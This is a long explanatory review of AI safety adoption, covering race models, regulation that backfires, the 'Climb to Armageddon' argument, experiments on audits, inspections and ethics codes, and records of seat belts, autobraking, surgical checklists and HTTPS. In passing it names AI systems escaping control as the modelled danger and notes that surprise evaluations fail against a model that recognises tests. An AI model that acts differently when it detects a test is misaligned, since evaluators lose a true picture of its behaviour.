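These percentages follow from the inputs to a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ to make developers spend 50% of their compute on capability research, so the model can't be evidence that they race this fast. The 6% also requires a rule that nearly stops capability research for almost six years.

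Gan also models a milder scenario, in which the race has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. A common rule reduces that chance to 3.8%, a gap of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario. The prize also matters less. If removing its link to speed is the first change, it closes 69% of the gap in the milder scenario and 91% in the main one. If developers first have to count all the hazard they cause, removing the link then closes only 20% and 39%, respectively.

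### Restraint by one developer, or more safety work by all

If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule on its own, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. A milder promise by one developer achieves a similar fraction of the reduction that would follow if all three made it. If one developer limits itself to 10%, the chance falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so. Rivals slow down in these examples, but if the prize were smaller, they could respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

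Gan also raises every developer's safety share of compute from 5% to 25%. The developers then increase capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all that remains, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. Under Gan's hazard formula, the chance would have fallen to about 46% if capability research had stayed at 50%, so the faster race offsets roughly a quarter of the benefit. When he makes safety research more productive instead, developers offset 26–34% of the benefit. Most of the remaining danger comes from how fast they were already racing.

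Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company remains free to choose its speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Its audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. The model does not cover how well the auditors would do their job.

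Developers could also remove the advantage of speed by all publishing their capability findings immediately. In the model, nobody could then get ahead, so developers would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan warns that in practice publication would be delayed, companies would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also benefit. He treats the danger as AI systems escaping control, so his calculation leaves out misuse, which open publication could make easier.

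The model has other limits relevant to adoption. Developers can't change their plans when they see a rival's lead. They also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so if they could choose their own safety share, they would move all their customer compute into safety. Gan avoids this by fixing the share, so he doesn't test whether developers would adopt safety measures voluntarily. He also notes that compute grows at a fixed rate, that safety learning does not increase with total compute, and that the model omits losses to the rest of society. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than 13 months, no value of κ makes developers settle on the 50% share.

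### Weak rules for downstream companies

A rule can also weaken safety by changing which company does the safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models the developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts the system to a particular use. The developer sets an initial level of safety, which the specialist can raise. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

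Suppose the developer and the specialist have equal costs and split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. If a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, the developer can stop investing, because the specialist will meet the minimum alone to stay in the market. Safety then falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. A minimum of 0.38 also lets the developer stop investing, and it leaves the product almost a quarter less safe than it was without regulation.

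Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires in this way for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share. The result requires safety to be a single quantity that the specialist can add as well as the developer can. This is doubtful for AI, since a deployer can add filters to a model it rents but may be unable to retrain it. The result also requires the specialist to comply in full and buyers to reward safety. If buyers didn't reward it, there would be no voluntary effort for the rule to displace.

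The best reply, from the same paper, is that a minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire, and that rules for both companies can do much better. In the example, requiring 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 from the specialist doubles the final safety level and raises both companies' profits. The companies could not rely on a private promise to do this, because the specialist would gain by doing less once the developer had invested. This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation. In practice, however, a regulator may not know what the unregulated level would be.

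### The "Climb to Armageddon" argument

Some philosophers go further and argue that safety measures themselves can make the outcome worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. If she asks for chalk when she is four feet up, giving it to her only means that she will fall from higher. The argument has four premises:

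1. A serious AI failure will happen at some point. (They suggest counting an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present the conclusion that people shouldn't provide safety measures as a puzzle and invite readers to find the faulty premise. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

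Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies to their argument. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Others accept a worse first failure but argue that total harm matters more, after accounting for what people learn from accidents and the good that AI does in the meantime. A third group would limit the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that even a brief lapse becomes disastrous once systems are powerful enough. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and make them less severe, and that these may be worthwhile.

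The first premise looks like the weakest. Suppose that without a measure, a failure that does 10 units of harm is certain. With the measure, the first failure does 100 units of harm but happens with probability q. The measure then reduces expected harm whenever q is below 10%. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that if the possible harm grows without limit, q has to approach zero. But their conclusion then depends on how quickly safety and danger grow, which they discuss but don't measure. Gan assumes that failure is not certain, because the danger ends with the takeoff period. In his model, extra safety work reduces the risk even after developers speed up.

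The third premise is more useful for thinking about adoption. It applies to measures that mainly make a system acceptable for sale and so let its developer build a stronger one, but not to measures that slow development or make a developer stop after a bad test result. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding and so advance faster. If so, wide adoption of a safety measure could increase danger, but they offer no evidence of how large this effect is.

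### Whether cheap safety methods need rules

The alignment researcher who replied to Casper wanted safety methods to be easy to use and to place little burden on companies. If the burden were small enough, companies might adopt the methods without being forced to. The race models support this hope much more for some kinds of burden than for others.

In the model by Han and colleagues, when the prize is large, the risk thresholds depend only on how much faster careless developers are, not on how much money carefulness costs. A measure that costs money but doesn't slow developers down therefore spreads easily. Even a small loss of speed changes this, because the faster developer takes the whole prize, however small its advantage. If careless developers are only 5% faster, carefulness spreads on its own when the risk is above 68%, which is not much lower than the 78% threshold when they are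 50% faster.

Delay matters less in Gan's contest, where a small delay only slightly reduces a developer's chance of winning. He doesn't work out which measures developers would adopt, but his payoff formula gives an answer if rivals keep their pace. In the main scenario, a developer would accept a one-month delay if the measure removed at least 6% of the hazard from its own systems. For a six-month delay, the figure is about 35%. If all three developers adopted the measure together, these thresholds would fall to about 0.2% and 1%. Measures between the joint and individual thresholds would benefit every developer if all adopted them, but each would decline them alone. Making a method faster to apply or more effective brings it closer to voluntary adoption.

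The structure of the industry could also help. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. Networks in which a few developers had many connections and most had few made unsafe development much less common and reduced the need for regulation. Networks in which every developer had the same number of neighbours made almost no difference. But the simulations used at least 100 developers, so they may be a better guide to companies that build products on AI models than to the handful of frontier developers.

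Of these models, Fudenberg and Koh's is the most favourable to restraint without a rule requiring it. Two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Safety work advances at a fraction g of a firm's top speed. Suppose the hazard jumps to a constant level λ as soon as the leading firm gets ahead of safety work. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain restraint. If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and a permanent race is not. Between these thresholds, both restraint and a permanent race are stable.

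With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.3, firms race if safety work advances at half their top speed. If it advances at nine tenths of that speed, restraint is stable and a permanent race is not. Better safety research can then substitute for a rule. The model assumes that safety work advances without either firm paying for it or having to adopt anything, and that the danger appears suddenly. Both assumptions make this substitution easier than it may be in reality. If the danger grows gradually with the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain stable however close the speed of safety work comes to the firms' top speed.

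The firms also need to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a system and releasing it, during which the rival can't observe the system. At intermediate levels of hazard, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough. With any delay, a race remains possible even when restraint would also be stable, so restraint requires each firm to expect it from the other. Real people may form that expectation more or less readily than the calculating players in these models.

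## Experiments on racing, auditing and ethics codes

Experiments can test the assumptions in race models about how people weigh speed against danger. The researcher changes one condition for some people or firms but not for others. If the groups are chosen at random, the change probably caused any later difference between them. The experiments described here involved paid volunteers, Indian factories, Californian employers and software developers, so it is uncertain how far each result applies to AI companies.

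### Racing for a prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers play rival companies in a technology race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development and then saw what the other had done. The rules were:

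- Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half.
- Two Safe players earned 1 point each in that round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each one.
- The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied got 50 each.
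- A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The groups differed only in the maximum risk. Over nine rounds, the average length of a game, two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 points when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60%, and 7 when it was 90%.

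Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. On average, people chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. At these speeds, Han and colleagues' race model predicts that carelessness spreads at 60% and carefulness at 90%. The volunteers showed no sign of such a switch, though the model's rules differ from the experiment's.

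The rules partly explain this. A single Unsafe move wins the whole prize against a rival who always plays Safe. Over nine rounds, that one move carries a setback risk of only 10%, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Some unsafe play therefore made sense in every group.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% risk group later, after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is barely significant in a simple comparison, and not significant after controlling for sex, age, nationality and taste for risk. The researchers also ran the three risk levels on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

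The positive findings come from patterns that the researchers looked for after the predictions had failed. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one, depending on the statistical model. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means about 65–70%. But the researchers didn't control the rivals' moves. If one player is habitually unsafe and the other copies her, her Unsafe moves will tend to follow his even though she isn't reacting to him. The type of model that the researchers had preregistered allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout. In that model, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

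The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant only if the analysis included players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again.

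Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and encourage cooperation. They may be right, but their experiment can't show it, because every group had a rival and the same prize. Testing this would require a group that developed the technology without a race, or one whose members could make binding promises to each other.

There are other reasons for caution in applying these results to AI companies. The volunteers decided alone, within two minutes, with a few pounds at stake. A company has a board, lawyers and engineers who may object, but it also has far more to gain from winning. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on other people, which if anything gives real developers less reason to be careful than the volunteers had. The null result is more useful for adoption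 because it suggests that a liability rule may change behaviour less than a calculation of expected losses implies.

### Paying and checking auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test a reform of pollution audits (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the regulator. The plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, but an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees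 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors had probably not taken all the samples they reported.

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers changed the system at a randomly chosen half of the plants for 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
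| Payment | The plant paid, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checking | Very little | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy, second year only | None | Auditors received 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the repeats |

Duflo and colleagues argue that each of these changes depended on the others. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing a better job. With checks alone, auditors would still hope that a lenient report would get them hired again. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

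Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings taken under the usual system, to measure how honest the auditors were. Auditors had reported roughly 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but only about 56% of the repeated readings were. Many of the false figures were just low enough to comply. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeated readings.

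The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported readings as compliant 18 percentage points less often under the reformed one. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the drop.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

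The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which may be because the regulator acted most severely on extreme violations. Fewer than 10% of cases with readings above the limit but less than 1.5 times as high led to a closure warning or an order to cut off utilities, compared with over 70% of cases with readings more than ten times the limit. The estimated reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues consider the extreme readings genuine, because these plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

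The researchers tested the whole package at once, so they can't say how much each part contributed. But when the bonus for accuracy began, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, while the comparison group showed no jump. This timing makes it likely that the bonus mattered, although the researchers did not randomise it separately.

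An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest. Under a similar reform, a public body would assign evaluators, pay them from a common fund and send a second team to repeat some of their tests. Even with similar rules, Gujarat's results would be harder to reproduce in AI, because Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, while specialists still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. More than 30 audit firms shared the work in Gujarat, but far fewer organisations are likely to have the skills and computing power to evaluate a frontier model. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI evaluator probably would.

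Plants also knew the dates of ordinary audit visits and could run their cleaning equipment just for those days. The colleges avoided this by arriving unannounced. Unannounced evaluations of AI models would help against a developer who prepares for them, but not against a model that recognises tests.

### Inspections by lottery

In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, had picked at random and inspected between 1996 and 2006. They compared 409 inspected firms with 409 that the agency could have picked but didn't, matched by industry, region and number of employees. All had a single site and at least ten employees.

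Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals, converted from a logarithmic scale, are wide, running from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years.

The inspections had no statistically significant effect on the firms' survival, employment or sales. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Employment at the inspected firms grew by an estimated 2.7% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval −0.5% to 5.8%) and sales by 0.2% (−8.4% to 8.8%). The inspections may have imposed a safety tax, but it was too small to detect in employment or survival. The estimate for sales is too imprecise to exclude a moderate loss.

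Levine explained that the study used insurance claims instead of employers' injury logs because inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order firms to fill them. An inspection can therefore increase recorded injuries while actual injuries fall. Studies of AI incidents face a similar problem, since a company that improves its monitoring will probably discover and report more failures.

The same three researchers later studied a federal lottery covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. According to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supported the work, injuries serious enough to cause days off work fell by 3% at the selected workplaces over the year of selection and the next three. At those that inspectors actually visited, the reduction was 4%. The result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Again, there was no significant effect on sales, employment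 or survival.

The federal study is much larger, so its smaller estimate deserves more weight as a guide to what inspections usually achieve. That estimate may be too low, for two reasons. In the three years after the lottery, inspectors visited 24% of the workplaces it hadn't selected. The injury figures also came from the federal safety agency's own data, so better record-keeping after an inspection could have hidden some of the improvement.

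Levine notes that a firm may improve after an inspection because it has to correct a violation, because the inspector tells it something useful, or because the visit makes managers think about safety. The lottery assigned whole inspections, so the study can't separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of advice.

In his testimony, Levine also warns about voluntary schemes. The US workplace safety agency gives special recognition to firms in its Voluntary Protection Programs, and it reports that their injury rates are far below average. But firms need a below-average rate to join and stay. Levine imagines 100 average firms that adopt the programme's methods, and supposes that the methods do nothing. Injuries will still fall at some firms by chance, and only those firms can join, so the programme will seem to have helped its members. Comparing AI companies that sign a safety commitment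 with those that don't can mislead in a similar way, because companies that were already careful may be more willing to sign.

The Californian results are most relevant to deployers, because there are many of them and their ordinary failures, such as wrong decisions or leaked data, may be frequent enough to count. Frontier developers are too few for a comparison of hundreds of firms, and the worst accidents they might cause are too rare to appear in a few years of records. Cal/OSHA's inspectors also enforced detailed rules that already existed. AI inspectors would need similarly detailed rules to know what to look for.

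### Showing developers a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested a much cheaper measure, the code of ethics for computing published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions and asked what they would do. They told only some of the participants to consider the ACM code.

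The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Murphy-Hill told his university's news service, NC State News (2018), that keeping a strong code up to date was admirable, but that the researchers had not found any effect on developers' decisions.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. If 168 people are split evenly into two groups and each answers one yes-or-no question, a difference between the groups must be about 22 percentage points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Eleven scenarios per person provide more information than one question, so this experiment could probably detect smaller differences, but it could still have missed a shift of a few points.

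In the same data, participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises research on software development. The sample was very small, and the researchers didn't assign the stories at random, so the participants who knew them may already have cared more about ethics.

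Of the four groups of participants, these software developers most resemble the staff of an AI company, but their task was the furthest from real work. They had no manager, deadline or bonus, and their answers had no consequences. Under real pressure, a code might have less effect or more, for instance by giving an engineer grounds to object to a release. A single reminder is also a poor test of a code that a company uses in training, promotions and release decisions. Still, the experiment counts against the hope that merely restating shared principles will change what developers do.

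### Incentives and information

The table lists what each experiment changed for the decision-makers. Gujarat appears twice because the reform affected auditors and plants differently.

| Experiment | Change | What it meant for the people deciding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Maximum setback risk of 60% or 90% | A much larger expected loss from unsafe play | No detectable difference |
| Gujarat, auditors | Assignment, pay and checking | Leniency no longer won business, and inaccuracy later reduced pay | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance |
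| Gujarat, plants | More truthful reports to the regulator | A greater chance of existing penalties | Pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower |
| Californian inspections | A visit from an inspector | Orders to correct violations, along with advice | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| Ethics code | An instruction to consider the code | No reward or penalty | No detectable difference |

A large change in incentives had no visible effect in the race, so the experiments don't simply show that incentives work and information doesn't. People may respond more to a penalty they have seen the authorities impose than to a probability on a screen. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator had ordered utilities cut off at about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. The volunteers in the race faced a penalty decided by a single chance event at the end, and only if they won or tied.

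The Gujarat reform mainly changed the information the regulator had. The legal limits and penalties for plants stayed the same, but the regulator received more accurate readings. Plant owners had reason to fear what the regulator would do with an honest audit, whereas the ethics code only informed developers, who could ignore it without consequence. If this difference explains the results, publishing an AI company's test results will matter most where a regulator, insurer or large customer is prepared to act on them.

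This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. The ethics-code study also differed from the Gujarat study in its participants, size and use of hypothetical choices, any of which could account for the missing effect. Researchers could test the explanation directly within one industry by assigning each software team an ethics code, an unannounced review with consequences, both or neither, and then examining the products the teams release.

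Regulators could collect some of this evidence as part of their normal work. Levine urged Congress to build rigorous evaluation into more government programmes. For example, an agency that can't inspect every company using AI in hiring or lending could choose which ones to inspect by lottery, as Cal/OSHA did, and compare later harm at the inspected companies with harm at the rest. The agency would need a record of harm that doesn't depend on the companies' own reports.

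## Adoption records from cars, surgery, the web and the chemical industry

Most experiments follow people for no more than a few years, but older industries have kept records for much longer. Some of these records cover both the use of a safety measure and the harm it was meant to prevent. None of the five described here comes from a randomised trial, so other changes at the time may explain part of each result.

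### Seat belts

Federal rules have required seat belts in new American cars since 1968, but in the early 1980s fewer than one front-seat occupant in five wore one. In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts, and most other states followed within a decade.

*The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*, by Polson, Werth and Enriquez, reports that 58% of people wore seat belts in 1994, when observers first measured use across the whole United States and 47 states had some kind of belt law. Use rose to 70.7% in 2000 and 88.5% in 2015, according to *NHTSA: Safety belt use continues to rise* in the magazine Safety+Health. By 2025 it was 91.3%, according to *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), a research note from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

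Many states' first seat belt laws let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. By 2025, 35 states let police stop a car for an unworn belt alone. In those states and Washington, DC, 91.9% of people wore belts, compared with 88.7% elsewhere. This gap is small, the margins of error overlap, and states where drivers were already willing to wear belts may have found it easier to pass strict laws. NHTSA also sends out its observers right after the yearly Click It or Ticket police campaign, so belt use may be lower at other times. The longer record, which is more informative, shows that four in ten people still went without a belt when nearly every state had a law. It took another three decades of stricter laws, police campaigns and changing habits to bring that down to one in eleven.

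NHTSA puts the efficacy of belts at 45%, meaning that a front-seat occupant of a car who wears one is 45% less likely to die in a crash. It estimates that belts saved 14,955 lives in 2017. This is a calculation based on their efficacy, since nobody can count deaths that didn't happen. If everyone on the road had the same risk of a serious crash, the share of deaths prevented would simply be efficacy times use:

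| Year | Belt use | Deaths prevented if everyone's crash risk were equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 58% | 26% |
| 2000 | 70.7% | 32% |
| 2015 | 88.5% | 40% |
| 2025 | 91.3% | 41% |

The risks are far from equal. In 2024, 8.8% of front-seat occupants were unbelted, but they made up 39.7% of those killed in the daytime. The missing belt accounts for only part of this. With an efficacy of 45% and equal crash risk, they would have made up about 15% of the dead. The rest of the gap implies that people who don't wear belts are nearly four times as likely to be in a crash that would kill an unbelted person, perhaps because they also drive faster or drink more. Belts then prevent about 33% of the deaths that would otherwise occur, rather than 41%. (The National Safety Council, a US safety charity, gives NHTSA's efficacy figure for light trucks as 60%, which would make the difference in crash risk somewhat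 smaller.)

The rate of seat belt use therefore overstates how much protection belts provide. Adoption figures for an AI safeguard would also overstate its protection if the most dangerous developers were the last to use it.

### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system detects an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Twenty carmakers that together sold about 99% of new cars in the United States promised in 2016 to put it in 95% of their vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds by the production year ending in August 2023. NHTSA brokered the agreement with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

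Every carmaker met the autobrake pledge, as IIHS reported in *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). This is the strongest voluntary success among the five cases.

| Production year ending in August | Carmakers at the target, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 |
| 2019 | 4 |
| 2020 | 10 |
| 2021 | 12 |
| 2022 | 15 |
| 2023 | 20 |

Early reports showed much lower adoption. In the first, NHTSA said that only four of the 20 carmakers had made the system standard on more than half of their 2017 models. Three years later, five still had it on fewer than half of their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Some then moved quickly as the deadline approached. Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Chrysler cars, went from 43% to over 95% in a single year, which IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge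 to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) calls the most progress of any company that year. General Motors went from 73% to 98% in the final year, and Porsche from 70% to 96%.

The pledge had a numerical target, a deadline and a yearly public report that named each company. Consumer Reports, a product-testing magazine, helped monitor it. Carmakers also had a commercial reason to comply, because IIHS and Consumer Reports gave better ratings to cars with good braking systems.

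The required performance was modest. A system passed if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. It didn't have to prevent the crash or detect pedestrians. The carmakers themselves reported how many vehicles had the system and attested that it met the performance standard. They could stop reporting once they reached the target, so IIHS carried some of its 2023 figures over from earlier years.

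An overall percentage can also hide a gap. The pledge did not require carmakers to count pickups and vans between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds until the production year beginning in September 2025. In 2023, General Motors already passed the 95% mark with these vehicles included, even though only 6% of them had the system. This gap matters because heavier vehicles do more damage in a collision.

IIHS had found that braking systems with a collision warning cut rear-end crashes by half, and from this it forecast that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. It is hard to say how many of these systems were installed because of the pledge, since some carmakers would have installed them anyway and almost no company stayed outside the pledge to serve as a comparison.

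After the voluntary effort, NHTSA proposed a rule in May 2023 and issued the final version in 2024. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The rule as issued gives most carmakers until September 2029, so in late 2026 no carmaker has to meet it. The pledge put a basic system into nearly every new car at least six years before a legal deadline, but the more demanding version still depends on the rule.

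### The surgical checklist

In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published a study of the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. The surgical team stops before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, allergies and the number of instruments. At eight hospitals around the world, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients after they introduced the checklist, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks of the study's publication.

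Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. More than a third of the hospitals later studied had started using one in April of that year. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of surgery before and after the change at 101 hospitals, more than 215,000 operations in all. After adjustment for differences between patients, the results were:

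| | Before | After | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Complications within 30 days | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |

Neither change was statistically significant. If the small drop in deaths was real, it amounted to about 60 fewer deaths in three months, and the confidence interval includes a reduction of up to a fifth. The checklist may therefore have helped, but the results rule out anything like the near-halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues had reported.

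One explanation is that surgical teams didn't follow the checklist faithfully. Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations, but Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health thought such figures unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The hospitals typically had one of their own staff, often an operating-room nurse, record whether the team had completed the checklist.

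Gagliardi, Straus, Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada about how teams used the checklist. Most said that teams went through it incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it as complete anyway. One surgeon explained that a nurse who left the box empty would have to tell a manager why the operation had gone ahead. Hospitals had often rewritten the list to fit their existing routines, which could remove the moments when the whole team was supposed to talk. Some staff had learned about the checklist from a letter or memo, and one nurse said there were no consequences for ignoring it.

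Only 51 of the 913 people whom Gagliardi and colleagues invited took part, and those with complaints may have been keener to talk. But other studies offer similar evidence. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, by Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), reports that hospitals there described checklists as standard practice, while a statewide survey found inconsistent use. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, also think that infrequent and careless use probably limits the checklist's effect.

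Another explanation is that the checklist was never as effective as the first study suggested. Haynes and colleagues compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, with no control group. Those hospitals started with a complication rate almost three times Ontario's, so they may have had more room to improve, although the two studies also covered different mixes of operations. *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, from the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, describes a debate over whether the checklist itself helped or the change in hospital culture that came with it. It also notes that outcomes improved in the original study even though teams didn't complete every item.

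A rough calculation suggests that fidelity can't easily explain the whole difference. Complications fell by 36% in the original study, and Ontario's confidence interval allows for a fall of at most about 10%. If the checklist could have achieved the same 36% in Ontario, hospitals there got less than three tenths of that effect. That is possible, but the original hospitals also used the list imperfectly. Urbach and colleagues found no larger benefit at hospitals that adopted the checklist early, which counts against the idea that it works where staff are enthusiastic but fails where the government pushes it. However, they note that studies combining a checklist with team training found effects similar to the original ones. Both explanations are probably partly right. Finding out would require observers in the operating room, because the hospitals' own records don't show whether staff did the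 checks carefully or only ticked the boxes.

The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that reports a safety review for every release. If the developer's own staff record the reviews, outsiders can't tell whether anyone read the test results before approving a release.

### Encrypted web traffic

HTTPS is a protocol that encrypts what passes between a browser and a website, so that someone on the same network or at an internet provider can't read or change it. To use it, a website needs a certificate, a digital document in which a recognised authority confirms who controls the web address. Site owners used to pay for certificates and install them by hand, and many owners of small sites didn't bother.

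In December 2015, a US nonprofit called the Internet Security Research Group opened Let's Encrypt, an authority that issues free certificates. A program on the website's server automatically proves control of the address, then obtains, installs and renews the certificate. Hosting companies could therefore turn on encryption for all their customers at once.

Browser makers then pressured websites to encrypt their pages. From January 2017, Google's Chrome labelled unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "not secure", and from July 2018 it labelled every unencrypted page this way. Let's Encrypt reported that 58% of the pages Firefox users loaded in June 2017 were encrypted, compared with 81% in February 2020. By then, Let's Encrypt was serving nearly 200 million websites with a full-time staff of 13.

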